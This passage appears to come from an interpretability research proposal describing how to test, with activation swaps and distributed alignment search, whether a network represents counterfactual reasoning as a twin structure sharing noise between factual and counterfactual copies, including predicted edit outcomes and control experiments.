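The difference between the two values of y forces the network to use both in a single run. Because the tables are random, the network can't learn one formula that turns the old y into the new one. It can still use the tables in different ways. For example, it could attach the numbers to the cells of the first table while reading, then look up y later without representing m separately.

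### Editing the noise and one copy

If a network does well on new tables, researchers can treat the twin network as the simple causal model and use distributed alignment search to find where the activations represent u, the factual m and the counterfactual m'. They then swap in values from other prompts. The possible results are:

| Edit | Factual y | Counterfactual y' | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
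| None | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| u becomes 3 in both copies | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| u becomes 3 in the factual copy only | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| u becomes 3 in the counterfactual copy only | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| The factual m becomes B | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| The counterfactual m' becomes C | 6 | 2 | −4 |

If the network has a twin structure, a single edit to u should give 4, and separate edits to m and m' should give 5 and −4. If no single edit to u gives 4, but two different edits give 7 and −1, the network has separate representations of the noise. Researchers would have to test this at several layers, because a network might represent u once and then copy it to two places, and an edit made after the copying would change only one value of y.

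The prompt that supplies the new value of u should have different tables and a different answer, say 7. If the edited network outputs 7 instead of 4, the swap has either moved the whole answer or changed only one copy, and the researchers would need a second source prompt with another answer to tell which.

The location of m and m' also matters. If both are present at the same layer and researchers can change each without affecting the other, the network holds the two situations side by side. If the same subspace contains m at one layer and m' at a later one, the network works through them in turn, keeping only the first result. That would be closer to the three-step method than to a twin network.

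A failure to find m and m' would be harder to interpret. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to test whether Llama-3.1-70B processes a series of changes to the contents of boxes one at a time. If it did, the earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers. The results suggested instead that the model processes the changes in parallel. A network might likewise combine the lookups in the two tables, so that editing u changes both values of y although no separate m exists. The effect of that edit would show that the two calculations share their noise, but not that the network contains a full copy of each situation.

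### Networks with known answers

The search for u, m and m' could find a match that isn't there, so researchers should first try it on networks where they know the right result. It should find no match in a network with random weights, provided the alignment map is simple and the test uses new tables. It should also find none in a network trained only on the additive chain, with the factual y in the prompt, if the network's answers come from the shortcut. Researchers could make sure of this by building a network that calculates the shortcut by design. The search should find a match in a network wired with two copies, like the one by Vlontzos and colleagues, once researchers have confirmed that the network uses its noise input. If it can't find even these copies, its results are weak evidence about whether other networks contain them.

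Swapping the same number of randomly chosen activations would show how often an edit produces the predicted answer by chance. Researchers could also use a prompt about two unrelated cases, each with its own lamp, that asks how much larger y is in the second. The arithmetic is the same, but the cases have separate hidden conditions, so changing u in the first should not affect the second. If one edit still changes both, the researchers have found something other than the noise of a particular case. They should also ask some counterfactual questions without the words "would have", because the edit might work only through a feature that responds to hypothetical wording.

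Researchers could give the task to an existing language model, but it would have to answer correctly without writing out its steps. Otherwise, one of the two copies could be in the text instead of inside the model. A small transformer trained on random tables would be easier to study. Finding a twin structure there would show that training can produce one, and researchers could then look for it in larger models trained on ordinary text.
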